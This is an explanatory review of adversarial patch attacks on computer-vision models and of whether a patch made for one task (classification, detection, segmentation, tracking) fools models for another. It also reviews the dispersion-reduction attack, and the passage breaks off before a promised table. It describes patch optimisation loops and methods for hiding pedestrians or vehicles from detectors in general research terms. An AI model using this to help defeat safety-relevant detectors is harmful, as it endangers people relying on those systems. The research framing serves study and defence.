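# Adversarial patches across vision tasks, and the role of relations between objects

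## What is an adversarial patch, and what does transfer across tasks mean?

An adversarial patch is a visible, bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a computer-vision model fail. The attacker can paste it into a digital image, or print it and place it in a camera's field of view. It looks like a small square of odd colours and shapes to a person, but it may cause a model to name the wrong object or miss a pedestrian.

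Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the attack in its present form in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a widely used image classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After they laid a printed sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had not designed the sticker for that scene. Such a patch is called *universal* because its maker doesn't need to know where it will be used, so one person can design it and many others can print it.

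Some vision models name the main object in an image. Others draw boxes around objects, estimate distances or describe a scene in words, and a car or robot may run several of these models on one camera image. Transfer across tasks means that a patch optimised against a model for one task also damages a model for a different task. Brown and colleagues expected little of this transfer. They thought that a classifier, which must give one label to an image that may contain several objects, learns to detect the most salient one, and that the patch exploits this by being more salient than real objects. A model that labels each object or pixel separately does not have to choose one object, so they expected it to label the patch as a toaster and treat the rest of the image as before.

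Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) soon challenged the salience account in *LaVAN*. They took images that a patch had caused a classifier to mislabel and computed which pixels would have to change to restore the correct label. Much of the necessary change lay outside the patch, and in some images almost all of it did. If the patch does not work simply by being more salient than everything else, the prediction that it stays harmless elsewhere in the image is also less certain.

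### The formula and the training loop

Pasting a patch into an image takes one line of arithmetic:

x_adv = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ δ

Here x is the clean image, with one grid of numbers from 0 (black) to 1 (white) for each colour channel. δ contains the patch's pixel values on a grid of the same size. The mask M is 1 where the patch is and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

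Suppose an image is a row of four grey pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9), and a patch covers the last two, so M = (0, 0, 1, 1). If δ = (0, 0, 1.0, 0.1), the first term keeps (0.2, 0.5, 0, 0), the second adds (0, 0, 1.0, 0.1), and the result is (0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 0.1). The patch replaces the last two pixels and leaves the first two unchanged. The size of the change has no limit, so the last pixel can go from nearly white to nearly black.

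The attacker's work lies in finding δ. This normally requires a surrogate model, one that the attacker can open and optimise against. The attacker also needs a loss, a number that gets smaller as the surrogate gets closer to the desired failure. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, set out the loop in full for ten patches that they published as a test set for classifiers:

1. Start from a square of random pixels, here 50 × 50 on images of 224 × 224, or about 5% of the area.
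2. Take a training image and paste the patch into it with a random rotation (up to 22.5 degrees either way) and a random shift (up to 68 pixels from the centre).
3. Run the patched image through the surrogates, in this case three classifiers, and compute each one's loss for the target label, for example "banana".
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch, which gives for every patch pixel the direction of change that would lower the loss. Add up the gradients over images and surrogates and move the pixels that way.
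5. Repeat, here for 5,000 passes through 20 training images.

Brown and colleagues varied the patch's size, location and angle. They defined the best patch p as the one that maximises E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))], where ŷ is the target label and A pastes p into image x at location l after applying transformation t. E is the mean over random draws of x, l and t.

An experiment by Karmon and colleagues shows the effect of that averaging. They first optimised a patch covering 2% of the image for one photograph and one position. It fooled the classifier, but shifting it by one pixel restored the original label with high confidence. They then optimised new patches, drawing a random photograph and position at every step. When they restricted these patches to ordinary pixel values and placed them in a corner of 100 photographs not used in the optimisation, the classifier ranked the target label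 first in 74.1% of cases.

The patch probably works across backgrounds because training averages over many of them. Pixel changes that help only against one background cancel out in the average, leaving a pattern that raises the target label's score against almost any background. Many of the resulting patches looked like crude miniatures of the target class, with fur or eyes.

The same reasoning applies to printing and photographing a patch, which also randomly shift its colours, tilt it, and add blur and noise. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included simulated versions of these changes in the average and named the method Expectation Over Transformation. Their best-known result uses an adversarial texture, an optimised pattern that covers a whole object, rather than a patch. They 3D-printed a turtle with optimised surface colours and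 photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. A classifier labelled 82% of the photographs "rifle" and 2% as a turtle.

A patch optimised for its average effect across many conditions works less well in each one. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured this loss in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, using patches on vehicle roofs in simulated aerial images and full access to the model under attack. Patches optimised separately for each of 24 frames erased from the model's output an average of 47.0% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch. A single patch optimised for all vehicles erased 6.5% on the same frames. Results for patches optimised on single images are therefore weak evidence of how well a printed sticker would work.

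### Outputs and scores of the different tasks

A patch can only cause the kind of failure that a task's output allows.

| Task | Output | Usual score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | One label for the image | Accuracy | Wrong label, or the attacker's chosen label |
| Object detection | Boxes, each with a label and a confidence | Mean average precision (mAP) | Missing, misplaced or invented box |
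| Semantic segmentation | A label for every pixel | Mean intersection over union (mIoU) | Part of an object takes another label |
| Depth estimation | A distance for every pixel | Root mean squared error against measured depth | Object appears nearer or farther than it is |
| Captioning | A sentence about the image | Similarity to captions written by people | Caption leaves out or invents an object |
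| Visual question answering | An answer to a question about the image | Share of correct answers | Wrong answer |
| Scene graph generation | Objects joined by relations, such as "person riding horse" | Share of true relations among the model's top guesses | Wrong or missing object or relation |

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box and the true box each cover 100 pixels and share 60, they cover 140 in total, so the IoU is 0.43. Under the common threshold of 0.5, the detector has missed the object. To compute mean average precision (mAP), an evaluator ranks a detector's boxes by confidence and uses an IoU threshold to decide which are correct. The evaluator then combines precision (the share of boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of objects found) into one score per class, and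 averages the scores over classes.

A summary score of this kind can mislead about how well an attack works. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports cases in which the patch that lowered mAP more was less effective by the paper's own measure of success. The term "attack success rate" also needs care because each paper defines it for itself. Pintor and colleagues' patches cut the accuracy of GoogLeNet, a classifier outside their set of surrogates, from 69.7% to 46.9%, but with the same patches GoogLeNet gave the attacker's chosen label in only 9.0% of cases.

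Models can also fail at the same task in different ways. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) put patches on images of people and sorted the failures by where the model placed its box. Some models returned no box. Others returned a well-formed box around the patch, or around neither the patch nor the person. A downstream planning system can detect a missing box but can't easily tell a misplaced box from a correct one.

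Comparing results across tasks is even harder, because a loss of ten mAP points can't be converted into an error of half a metre in depth. Shrestha and colleagues avoid this problem for two tasks by checking only whether the model locates each vehicle. They take the vehicles it located in the clean image and count how many it no longer locates once the patch is in place.

Many of these models still share components. A vision network usually consists of a backbone, which turns the image into feature maps (grids of numbers that describe what is where), and a head, which turns those features into the output for a particular task. *DINOv3* (2025), for example, attaches one linear head for segmentation and another for depth to the same frozen backbone. Several depth and geometry models, including the Depth Anything series, also build on pretrained weights from the DINO family, according to *Last-Layer-Centric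 Feature Recombination* (2026). A patch that corrupts the features could in principle corrupt the output of every head that uses them.

### Kinds of transfer and forms of attack

Researchers use the word "transferable" for at least four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

The averaging in the training loop helps a patch transfer to new images. Transfer to new models, or cross-model transfer, means that a patch made on a surrogate model also works on a different target model that does the same task. Attackers depend on it in the black-box setting, where they have no access to the target's weights and gradients. An attack with that access is called white-box. A patch can be much less effective on the target than on the surrogate. Pintor and colleagues' patches made SqueezeNet, one of the surrogates, output the chosen label in 61.0% of cases, compared with 10.6%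 for Inception v3, which was not a surrogate. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong cross-model transfer, from one detector to another.

Cross-task transfer is harder because the target model produces a different type of output. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) concludes that patches made for classification usually fail against detectors. A detector proposes many regions and evaluates each one, so a single salient spot does not determine the outcome. Classification patches can still have some effect. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that they lowered one detector's mAP from 36.88 to 33.62.

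A patch that transfers in other ways can still fail in the physical world. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found the printed colours about 46% less vivid than those requested. Their trial of printed decals on model vehicles detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out the success rate they had seen in simulation. Liang and colleagues use "physical" in their title to describe the threat they have in mind, but all their tests were digital.

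The form of the attack also matters. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, group attacks by how much of an object's surface they alter. This separates patches from related attacks such as adversarial textures, which cover a whole object, such as a car or a piece of clothing. A texture works from many angles, whereas a flat patch works only from certain viewpoints, as *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) points out.

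A full-image perturbation adds faint noise to every pixel, with a cap on how much each pixel can change. With a cap of 0.03, all four pixels in the earlier example could change, but the last could only move from 0.9 to a value between 0.87 and 0.93. An attacker has to break into the camera system to apply such noise, as *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes, while a patch requires only access to the scene. The difference matters for transfer because full-image noise acts directly on every region for which a model must produce an output, while a patch acts directly on only one region and has to influence the others from there.

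### The size-matched control

Any patch hides whatever is behind it. If a detector misses a person whose chest is covered by a patch, the cause may be the optimised pattern or just the hidden chest. To tell which, the experimenter runs a size-matched control, repeating the test with a harmless patch, such as a plain grey square, of the same size and in the same place.

Shrestha and colleagues subtract the success rate of an unoptimised decal from that of a patch of the same size and call the difference "net". In their simulated images, a patch optimised jointly against one segmentation model and one detector made DeepLabv3, a different segmentation model, miss 76.8% of the vehicles it had found before. The decal made it miss 17.3%, so the net effect was about 60 percentage points. For the detector FCOS, the figures were 5.3% with the patch and 4.9% with the decal. Without the control, the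 FCOS result would look like a weak attack, but the decal accounts for almost all of it.

Subtracting the failure rate under a grey square can understate the effect of an adversarial patch. Suppose a model fails on 40 of 100 images with the grey square and on all 100 with the patch. Subtraction gives 60%, even though the patch broke every case that the grey square had not. Liang and colleagues therefore keep only the images on which the model succeeds under the grey square, and report the share of those that the patch breaks, which in this example is 60 out of 60. Raw failure rates would overstate the patch's effect on models that draw tight boxes, because these models lose the required overlap most easily when anything covers the middle of a person.

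As a control, Brown and colleagues compared their patch with an ordinary picture of a toaster, to test whether an optimised patch works better than a picture of the target object. Pintor and colleagues used random patches for a similar purpose.

A control tested on one task or model cannot replace a control tested on another. Shrestha and colleagues' harmless decal defeated DeepLabv3 on 17.3% of vehicles but SegFormer-B0, which does the same task, on only 0.1%. Without a decal, SegFormer-B0 missed much of one box truck's featureless roof, and adding a grey square improved the overlap between its prediction and the ground truth in 96% of the views.

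## Does a patch made for one vision task fool another?

Most of the direct evidence concerns one pair of tasks, classification and object detection. When researchers paste patches made for classifiers into images, detectors lose a little accuracy on those images. The experiments don't show how much of that loss comes from the optimised pattern and how much from the patch covering part of the image.

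### Why a classification patch may fail on a detector

In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted Brown and colleagues' toaster patch into a photograph and ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on it. The detector still found and named every object. From this one example, they concluded that patches made for classifiers do not fool detectors. They gave no mAP for the toaster patch, so the size of its effect remained unknown.

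Their explanation is based on how detectors work. Faster R-CNN computes a feature map of the image and slides a small window over it. At each position, it scores nine candidate boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, for how likely each is to contain an object. It then classifies the high-scoring regions, called proposals, one by one. YOLO, another family of detectors, skips the proposal step and predicts several boxes for each cell of a grid, but it also makes many separate decisions.

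A classifier gives an image one label, so a patch only has to change that label. Liu and colleagues put the number of regions in Faster R-CNN at about 20,000 per image, and a patch may change the results for only the few regions that contain it. The expected result is an extra box around the patch. Sharma and colleagues describe two kinds of attack on stop-sign detectors. A creation attack makes the detector report a sign that isn't there, and a disappearance attack makes it miss a real one. By this reasoning, a patch made for a classifier could at best achieve a creation attack.

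Even the extra box may not appear. The detectors in Liu and colleagues' main experiments can output only the 20 object classes of the Pascal VOC dataset, which do not include toasters. If the detector in their example was one of these, it could not have labeled anything a toaster.

Liu and colleagues then optimised a patch, called DPatch, directly against detectors. They gave each training image a false annotation in which the only object was the patch, boxed by its outline and labelled with a class of the attacker's choice, such as "tv". The loss measured how far the detector's boxes and labels were from this annotation, and training changed only the patch. A patch can lower this loss only if the detector marks the patch as an object and treats everything else as background.

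A 20 × 20 pixel patch in the corner of every image reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10 to 0.98. The regions the detector selected for classification clustered around the patch, whereas on clean images they were spread across the picture. The effect depended heavily on the label the attacker chose. A "cow" patch reduced mAP to 0.38, but a "boat" patch reduced it only to 33.50.

Having many regions does not protect a detector, because one small patch can suppress nearly all of them if it is trained to. The toaster patch probably fails on detectors because it was trained only to raise the toaster score for the whole image, not to remove other objects. Its failure therefore does not show that detectors resist patches in general.

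However, the DPatch figures have a serious flaw. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) points out that Liu and colleagues never limited the patch's pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, so their patches are not valid images. The paper also reports that valid images are hard to obtain with the DPatch loss, and that a different loss produces stronger attacks.

The same flaw may explain why DPatch transferred so well between detectors, since values far outside the normal range probably disturb networks of any design. A patch optimised on YOLO cut Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72, and one optimised on Faster R-CNN cut YOLO's from 65.70 to 0.02. Later attacks with valid pixels have rarely come close to this.

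### A test of classification patches on five detectors

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal make the measurement that Liu and colleagues left out. They took the ten local patches that Pintor and colleagues had optimised on three classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet) and pasted them into photographs from COCO, a standard detection dataset. They then ran five detectors that had not been used to optimise the patches. In a further condition, they also added random noise to the whole image to imitate ordinary camera noise. They did not optimise this noise, so it is not a full-image attack.

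| Detector | mAP, clean | mAP, patch | Share lost to patch | mAP, patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.88 | 33.62 | 8.8% | 20.89 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 8.9% | 15.87 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 8.4% | 34.70 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 7.9% | 19.35 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 9.1% | 25.54 |

Kumar and Agarwal call the attack "task-agnostic", but their data support a weaker claim because they tested neither a harmless patch of the same size nor noise alone.

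Without noise, the patches lowered mAP by 3.0 to 4.4 points. If they kept their original share of about 5% of the image, they would have hidden some small objects completely and parts of larger ones, as any square of that size would. False boxes with the patch's target label can't explain the whole loss. mAP is the average of the scores for COCO's 80 object classes, so if a "banana" patch ruined only the score for bananas, mAP could fall by at most 100/80 = 1.25 points. The patches must therefore have lowered the scores of other classes too, either by covering objects or by disturbing the detector's features.

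The detectors' losses weakly suggest that the patches worked by occlusion rather than through their optimised pattern. All five detectors lost nearly the same share of their mAP, but the same patches affected classifiers very unevenly, cutting the accuracy of Xception from 74.94% to 38.88% and that of ViT-B/16, a transformer, only from 85.10% to 82.68%. Occlusion should produce fairly even losses because it removes the same pixels for every model, while an optimised pattern usually works much better on some designs than on others. The evidence is weak because four of the five detectors belong to the YOLO family. Repeating the test with grey squares in the same places would settle the question.

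The much larger losses with noise are even weaker evidence of the patch's effect, because the published figures fit two very different cases. If noise alone lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 36.88 to 24, the patch would have lowered it by about 3 more points, the same as on clean images, and noise would not have made the patch more harmful. If noise alone lowered it only to 32, the patch would have lowered it by another 11 points, and noise would have made the patch far more harmful.

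Kumar and Agarwal do provide evidence that noise strengthens a patch against classifiers, because for these they also count how often the model gives the label the attacker chose. Gaussian noise raised this share from 7.04% to 27.72% for ResNet-50 and from 46.11% to 78.31% for ResNet-18. Random noise alone would seldom push a classifier towards one particular label, so it must have helped the patch. For detectors, they report only mAP, which falls when anything degrades the image. A similar count for detectors would be the number of false boxes that carry the patch's target label.

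### How far attacks carry within a single task

Attacks also weaken when they move to a different model for the same task, which gives a baseline for the results on detectors. Pintor and colleagues' patches reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier, which was not one of the surrogates, by about 26%. They reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN, which had a ResNet-50 backbone in this test, by about 9%. This suggests that changing the task as well as the model weakens the attack further, though the comparison is rough because accuracy and mAP measure different things.

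In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks transfer between pedestrian detectors for high-mounted surveillance cameras. Their attack uses clothing with an adversarial texture that covers about 85% of the body, rather than a local patch. They optimised textures on several detectors and tested each texture on the other detectors.

A texture made on YOLOv5 defeated YOLOv2 in 87.05% of cases, but textures made on YOLO models defeated Faster R-CNN in only 3.81% to 29.90% of cases. Transfer between YOLO models and D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, depended on direction. Textures made on D-DETR defeated YOLO models in about 74% of cases, while textures made on YOLO models defeated D-DETR in 16.19% to 61.90%.

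In their controls, clothing in plain white, plain grey or random noise caused Faster R-CNN to fail in 5.5% to 6.3% of cases at an IoU threshold of 0.5, so the 3.81% at the bottom of the range is no better than the controls. The same clothing caused YOLOv2 to fail in 13% to 17% of cases, so the 74% for the D-DETR textures is a real effect.

But the paper's figures for Faster R-CNN conflict. In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues report that a texture made on YOLOv2 defeated Faster R-CNN in 79.24% of cases, far outside the range they give for YOLO textures. The claim that transfer to Faster R-CNN is weak therefore needs confirmation from another source.

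Huang and colleagues attribute the weak and lopsided transfer to differences in the detectors' heads and training objectives. Their experiment can't establish this, because the backbones differ too. The older YOLO models use variants of a network called Darknet, while Faster R-CNN and D-DETR use ResNet-50.

For segmentation, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, provide a cleaner comparison. They used a local patch that covers 1.9% of a street scene, pasted digitally, and tested a patch of random pixels as a control. They also tested a patch made by an earlier method on one segmentation model, PIDNet-S. On PIDNet-S itself, that patch lowered mIoU by 8.6 points more than random pixels did. On four other segmentation models it had no clear effect beyond the control:

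| Target model | mIoU, clean | Random pixels | Patch made on PIDNet-S | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-M | 86.8 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 73.9 |
| PIDNet-L | 90.4 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 75.3 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.5 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 64.1 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 60.4 |

The patch made on PIDNet-S had no measurable effect on PIDNet-M, a larger version of the same model. A patch can therefore depend so closely on the details of one model that it fails on a similar model for the same task.

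Aggarwal and colleagues improved transfer by training the patch for it. They first optimised it against SegFormer, a transformer-based segmentation model, and then against SegFormer and PIDNet-S together. Gradients from two models often push the same patch pixel in opposite directions, so the updates partly cancel out. To reduce this, they added a training term that rewards patches on which the two models' gradients point in similar directions. They also placed the patch where SegFormer was least certain of its labels. On the four target models, the finished patch lowered mIoU by 6.5 to 14.7 points more than random pixels did. All of these are segmentation models, so the result does not show whether the patch would transfer to other tasks.

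In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers, detectors, segmentation models and depth estimators. They optimised a new patch for each task, and their transfer tables pair models that do the same task. Their results show that one method can produce patches for many tasks, but not that a patch made for one task works on another.

Jiang and colleagues designed their patches to change a model's output only when a trigger is present, such as a traffic cone beside a stop sign or coloured light on the patch. They count a success only if the model gives the intended output both with and without the trigger. This is stricter than most definitions, so their rates can be compared only with each other. Segmentation patches with the cone as trigger succeeded in 88% to 96% of cases on the model used to make them. The rate was 47% to 60% when patches were transferred between the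 transformer-based models SegFormer and SETR, and 19% to 39% when they were transferred between either of these and the convolutional network DeepLabV3.

In simulated tests with coloured light, patches made on one detector hid a stop sign from another detector more often than they made it report the sign as a traffic light, for all six pairs of detectors. Patches made on YOLOv3, for example, hid the sign from Faster R-CNN 82.5% of the time and produced the wrong label 41.0% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that many different patterns can lower a detector's confidence, while a particular wrong label requires the features of that class. Pintor and colleagues optimised their patches for particular labels, the goal that transferred less well in the coloured-light tests. A classification patch optimised only to suppress the correct label might do more damage to detectors, but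 Kumar and Agarwal did not test one.

### Between detection and segmentation

Detection and segmentation would make a good test of cross-task transfer, because both tasks require a model to locate every object. The closest experiment with a local patch and proper controls is Shrestha and colleagues' study of printable decals on vehicle roofs. They optimised each decal against a segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, and a detector, RetinaNet, at the same time. Each model's loss measures the strength of its "vehicle" response within the vehicle's true outline, excluding responses already below a threshold. They divided both losses by the same area before adding them, so that the difference in the models' resolutions would not make one loss dominate.

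They then tested the decals under thirteen conditions, including six ordinary segmentation models, a segmentation model that takes its class from a text prompt, and four detectors. After they subtracted the effect of a size-matched control, no detector's net failure rate exceeded 2.6 percentage points. They conclude that most of the decals' apparent success against detectors comes from having any object on the roof. But on the segmentation model DeepLabv3-R101, the decal in printable colours had a net effect of about 12 points.

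A lack of detection training is unlikely to explain this gap, since the optimisation included a detector. The way the decal works may explain it. Using Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions behind a model's decision, Shrestha and colleagues found that the decal suppresses evidence of the vehicle underneath it without drawing the model's attention to itself. A detector may still recognise the vehicle from the bonnet, sides and shadow and draw a box around the whole vehicle, whereas a segmentation model has to label the roof pixels themselves.

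The patch's colours also affected which models failed. Shrestha and colleagues compared two patches with otherwise identical settings, one limited to colours their printer could reproduce and one using a uniform range of digital colours. The printable patch was stronger on three of the six ordinary segmentation models, while the other was stronger on the text-prompted model and two of the four detectors. Averaging results over tasks can hide this variation, as can testing only one model per task.

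Every decal was trained on both segmentation and detection, so the study doesn't measure transfer from one task to the other. Its results do make strong transfer from segmentation to detection look less likely for patches of this kind, since a patch not trained against a detector would probably do no better on detectors than one that was. They provide no similar evidence about transfer from detection to segmentation. The results also come from simulation, and the trial with printed decals established only an upper limit of 13.3% on the success rate.

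### From detection to tracking and 3D detection

Huang and colleagues also report what they call cross-task transfer, from pedestrian detection to tracking, which means following the same person from frame to frame. They again used their clothing texture as the attack. The rates below are the share of cases in which tracking failed.

| Tracker | How it finds the person | Clean | With texture |
|---|---|---|---|
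| DeepSort | Links boxes from a detector | 7.69% | 56.72% |
| ByteTrack | Links boxes from a detector, including uncertain ones | 8.46% | 89.46% |
| QDTrack | Detects people and compares their appearance over time | 14.62% | 29.23% |
| SiamRPN++ | Matches a stored image of the person, with no detector | 4.62% | 6.15% |

DeepSort and ByteTrack build their tracks from a detector's boxes, so they have nothing to link when the detector misses a person. DeepSort's longest run of lost frames grew from 10 to 74. Their failure shows that they depend on the detector, not that the texture can fool a tracker by itself. SiamRPN++ does not use a detector, so it was the only one of these trackers that could show whether the texture transfers directly to a different way of finding people. The texture had almost no effect on it, raising its failure rate by only 1.5 percentage points. When one model's output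 is another model's input, studies that report damage to the whole pipeline need to separate direct effects on the second model from errors passed on by the first.

A test on 3D detection gave a more positive result. Sparse4D-v3 locates objects in three dimensions from several cameras and combines information over time. Huang and colleagues found that it missed pedestrians in 36.01% of cases without an attack and in 65.84% with their texture. Its average precision fell by less, from 59.97 to 51.91. Results for other attacks designed for ordinary detectors varied. One raised the failure rate to 64.61%, while two others left it at 36.21%, almost the same as without an attack. The comparison did not include plain or random clothing as a control. Two-dimensional and three-dimensional detection are also more similar to each other than classification and detection are.

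### Pairs of tasks with and without measurements

The evidence covers only a few of the possible pairs, and the form of attack differs from one to the next.

| Attack made for | Tested on | Form of attack | Result | Control on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Detection | Local patch | mAP falls by 8% to 9% | None |
| Detection | Tracking | Texture on clothing | Large where the tracker needs a detector, otherwise very small | Clean images only |
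| 2D detection | 3D detection | Texture on clothing | Failures rise from 36% to 66% | Clean images only |
| Segmentation and detection together | Other models for both tasks | Local patch | About 12 points net on one segmentation model, at most 2.6 on detectors | Size-matched decal |

None of these experiments tests a local patch made only for detection on segmentation, or the reverse. Researchers have used a texture optimised only against a detector to attack segmentation models, but a texture alters the whole surface of an object, including most of the pixels that a segmentation model has to label. The experiments also do not test local patches made for classification on segmentation or depth estimation, or local patches made for depth estimation on any other task. Full-image perturbations made on classifiers have been tested on other tasks for longer, but those tests cannot replace tests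 of a patch.

In the test of classification patches, none of the five detectors used a backbone from the three surrogate classifiers. The backbone and the task both changed at once, so either change could explain the patches' small effect. The test does not show whether a patch transfers better when the two tasks share a backbone with the same weights, as they do when their heads are attached to a frozen DINOv3 model.

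## Why can one disturbance upset several tasks at once?

The usual explanation is that models for different tasks compute similar features. An attack that ruins these features can damage every output that depends on them, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the tasks are. Tests with full-image perturbations fit this explanation well, but the same attack is harder with a patch, which changes only part of the image.

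### The shared-feature account

Suppose a car's vision system computes one feature map from each camera image and sends it to two heads, one that draws boxes around objects and one that estimates distances. If an attack makes the features of a pedestrian resemble those of an empty road, both heads will probably miss the pedestrian. This holds whichever head the attacker optimised against, and even if the attacker used neither.

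When each task has its own network, the account also depends on the assumption that separately trained networks learn similar features. This is most plausible for early layers, which respond to edges, colours and simple textures that help with almost any visual task. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) used this assumption to design an attack in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*. They optimised noise on image classifiers and tested it on detectors, segmentation models and some commercial services.

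Lu and colleagues took their idea from photographs, where objects fade into the background when the contrast is low enough. They expected that lowering the "contrast" of a feature map would similarly make objects hard for a network to recognise. They measured this contrast by dispersion, the standard deviation of the values in the map.

### How dispersion reduction works

The attack is a full-image perturbation, and the attacker computes it separately for each image:

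1. Run the image through a surrogate classifier as far as a chosen layer, and record the feature map there.
2. Compute the standard deviation of all the values in the map.
3. Compute the gradient of that number with respect to every pixel.
4. Move the pixels in the direction that lowers it.
5. Clip the result so that no pixel differs from the original by more than 16 of the 255 brightness levels.
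6. Repeat, in the main tests 100 times.

Dispersion reduction needs only the image and the first part of a network, with no label or task loss. An ordinary attack on a classifier needs the correct label so that it can push the output away from that label.

The attacker does have to choose a layer. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) compared three depths on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in an earlier version of the work, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*. The scores below are the target models' scores under attack, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

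| Surrogate and layer | Inception-v3, accuracy | DenseNet, accuracy | RetinaNet, mAP | YOLOv3, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, shallow | 52.5% | 29.3% | 31.8 | 42.3 |
| VGG-16, middle | 28.7% | 34.6% | 18.3 | 33.8 |
| VGG-16, deep | 35.5% | 44.8% | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, shallow | 53.7% | 63.1% | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-152, middle | 25.8% | 34.7% | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-152, deep | 28.4% | 41.5% | 20.5 | 38.5 |

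Jia and colleagues concluded that middle layers work best, and the middle layer was the most effective in five of the eight comparisons. But with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the deep layer did more damage to both detectors than the middle layer. If networks shared only simple early features, the shallow layer should have transferred best, but it did so in only one comparison.

Lu and colleagues' explanation depends on how far the noise can flatten the features at each layer, and has little to do with sharing. In shallow layers, the cap on pixel changes limits this flattening. Near the output, the features' standard deviation is already small, so the noise can't reduce it much further. In their tests on VGG-16, the middle layers showed the largest fall in standard deviation and the largest loss of accuracy in the target models. An attacker can therefore choose a good layer using only the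 surrogate, by finding where the standard deviation falls most.

### What flattening does to an output

Lu and colleagues support the method with an argument about a simplified network. Let a = (a₁, …, aₙ) be the features at the attacked layer, with mean ā, and let an output y be their weighted sum, y = w·a = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ. The output could be a classifier's score for "dog" or a segmentation model's score for "road" at one pixel.

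The standard deviation of the features is

Std(a) = √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1) )

and its gradient with respect to feature i is

(aᵢ − ā) / ((n − 1) Std(a))

A small step of size α against this gradient lowers the features that are above the mean and raises those below it. Multiplying the change in each feature by its weight and adding up gives the change in the output:

Δy = −α Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − ā) / ((n − 1) Std(a)) = −α Cov(w, a) / Std(a)

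Cov(w, a) is the sample covariance of the weights and the features. It is positive when the output's larger weights are on the features that are large in this image. In that case the step lowers the output, whatever the task.

The formula that Lu and colleagues published has an extra factor of 2√(n − 1) because of a mistake in the gradient. Jia and colleagues give the correct gradient. The argument depends only on the sign, which is the same in both versions.

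For example, the features a = (4, 1, 1, 2) have mean 2, deviations (2, −1, −1, 0) and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. Suppose the correct output equals the first feature, 4, and a rival output equals the last, 2. The covariance for the correct output is 2/3, so a small step lowers that output by about 0.47α. The covariance for the rival is zero, so the step leaves the rival output unchanged. If the attacker flattens the features completely while keeping their mean, they become (2, 2, 2, 2) and both outputs equal 2.

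The argument shows that flattening lowers this kind of output, but not that a wrong answer overtakes it. A classifier picks the label with the highest output, and here the correct output and its rival are tied, so small remaining differences would decide the label. Many detectors instead report an object only if its score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 3, the detector would lose the object if its score fell from 4 to below 3, even if no rival's score rose.

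Complete flattening would also remove the information any head needs. If every feature has the same value c, each output equals c times the sum of its weights, plus any constant the network adds. Two images with the same c would then produce identical outputs, even if one contained a dog and the other a bus.

However, the attack can increase an output that is large on natural images, although Lu and colleagues write that it always reduces such outputs. An output can be large without having a positive covariance. With the weights w = (1, 2, 2, 1), the output for the features above is 10, and flattening them raises it to 12. Such outputs may be rare in trained networks, but the argument doesn't exclude them.

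The derivation also assumes that the attacker can change the features freely. In practice the attacker changes pixels, each pixel affects many features at once, and the cap prevents complete flattening. Finally, the calculation covers only outputs computed from the attacked features. Noise that flattens the features of VGG-16 may not flatten those of a separately trained detector, so only experiments can show whether the attack transfers.

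### Tests on detectors and segmentation models

Lu and colleagues used three classifiers as surrogates: VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152. The targets were five detectors and two segmentation models, all convolutional networks of the late 2010s. No target had the same backbone as a surrogate, so the tests cover separate networks with similar features, not heads on one shared backbone.

They compared dispersion reduction with four attacks designed for classifiers. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly takes small steps that raise the classifier's loss for the correct label. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also continues in the direction of earlier ones. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image during optimisation, and TI-DIM also averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image. All the attacks had the same cap of 16 levels. The table gives the targets' average scores, and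 lower scores again mean stronger attacks.

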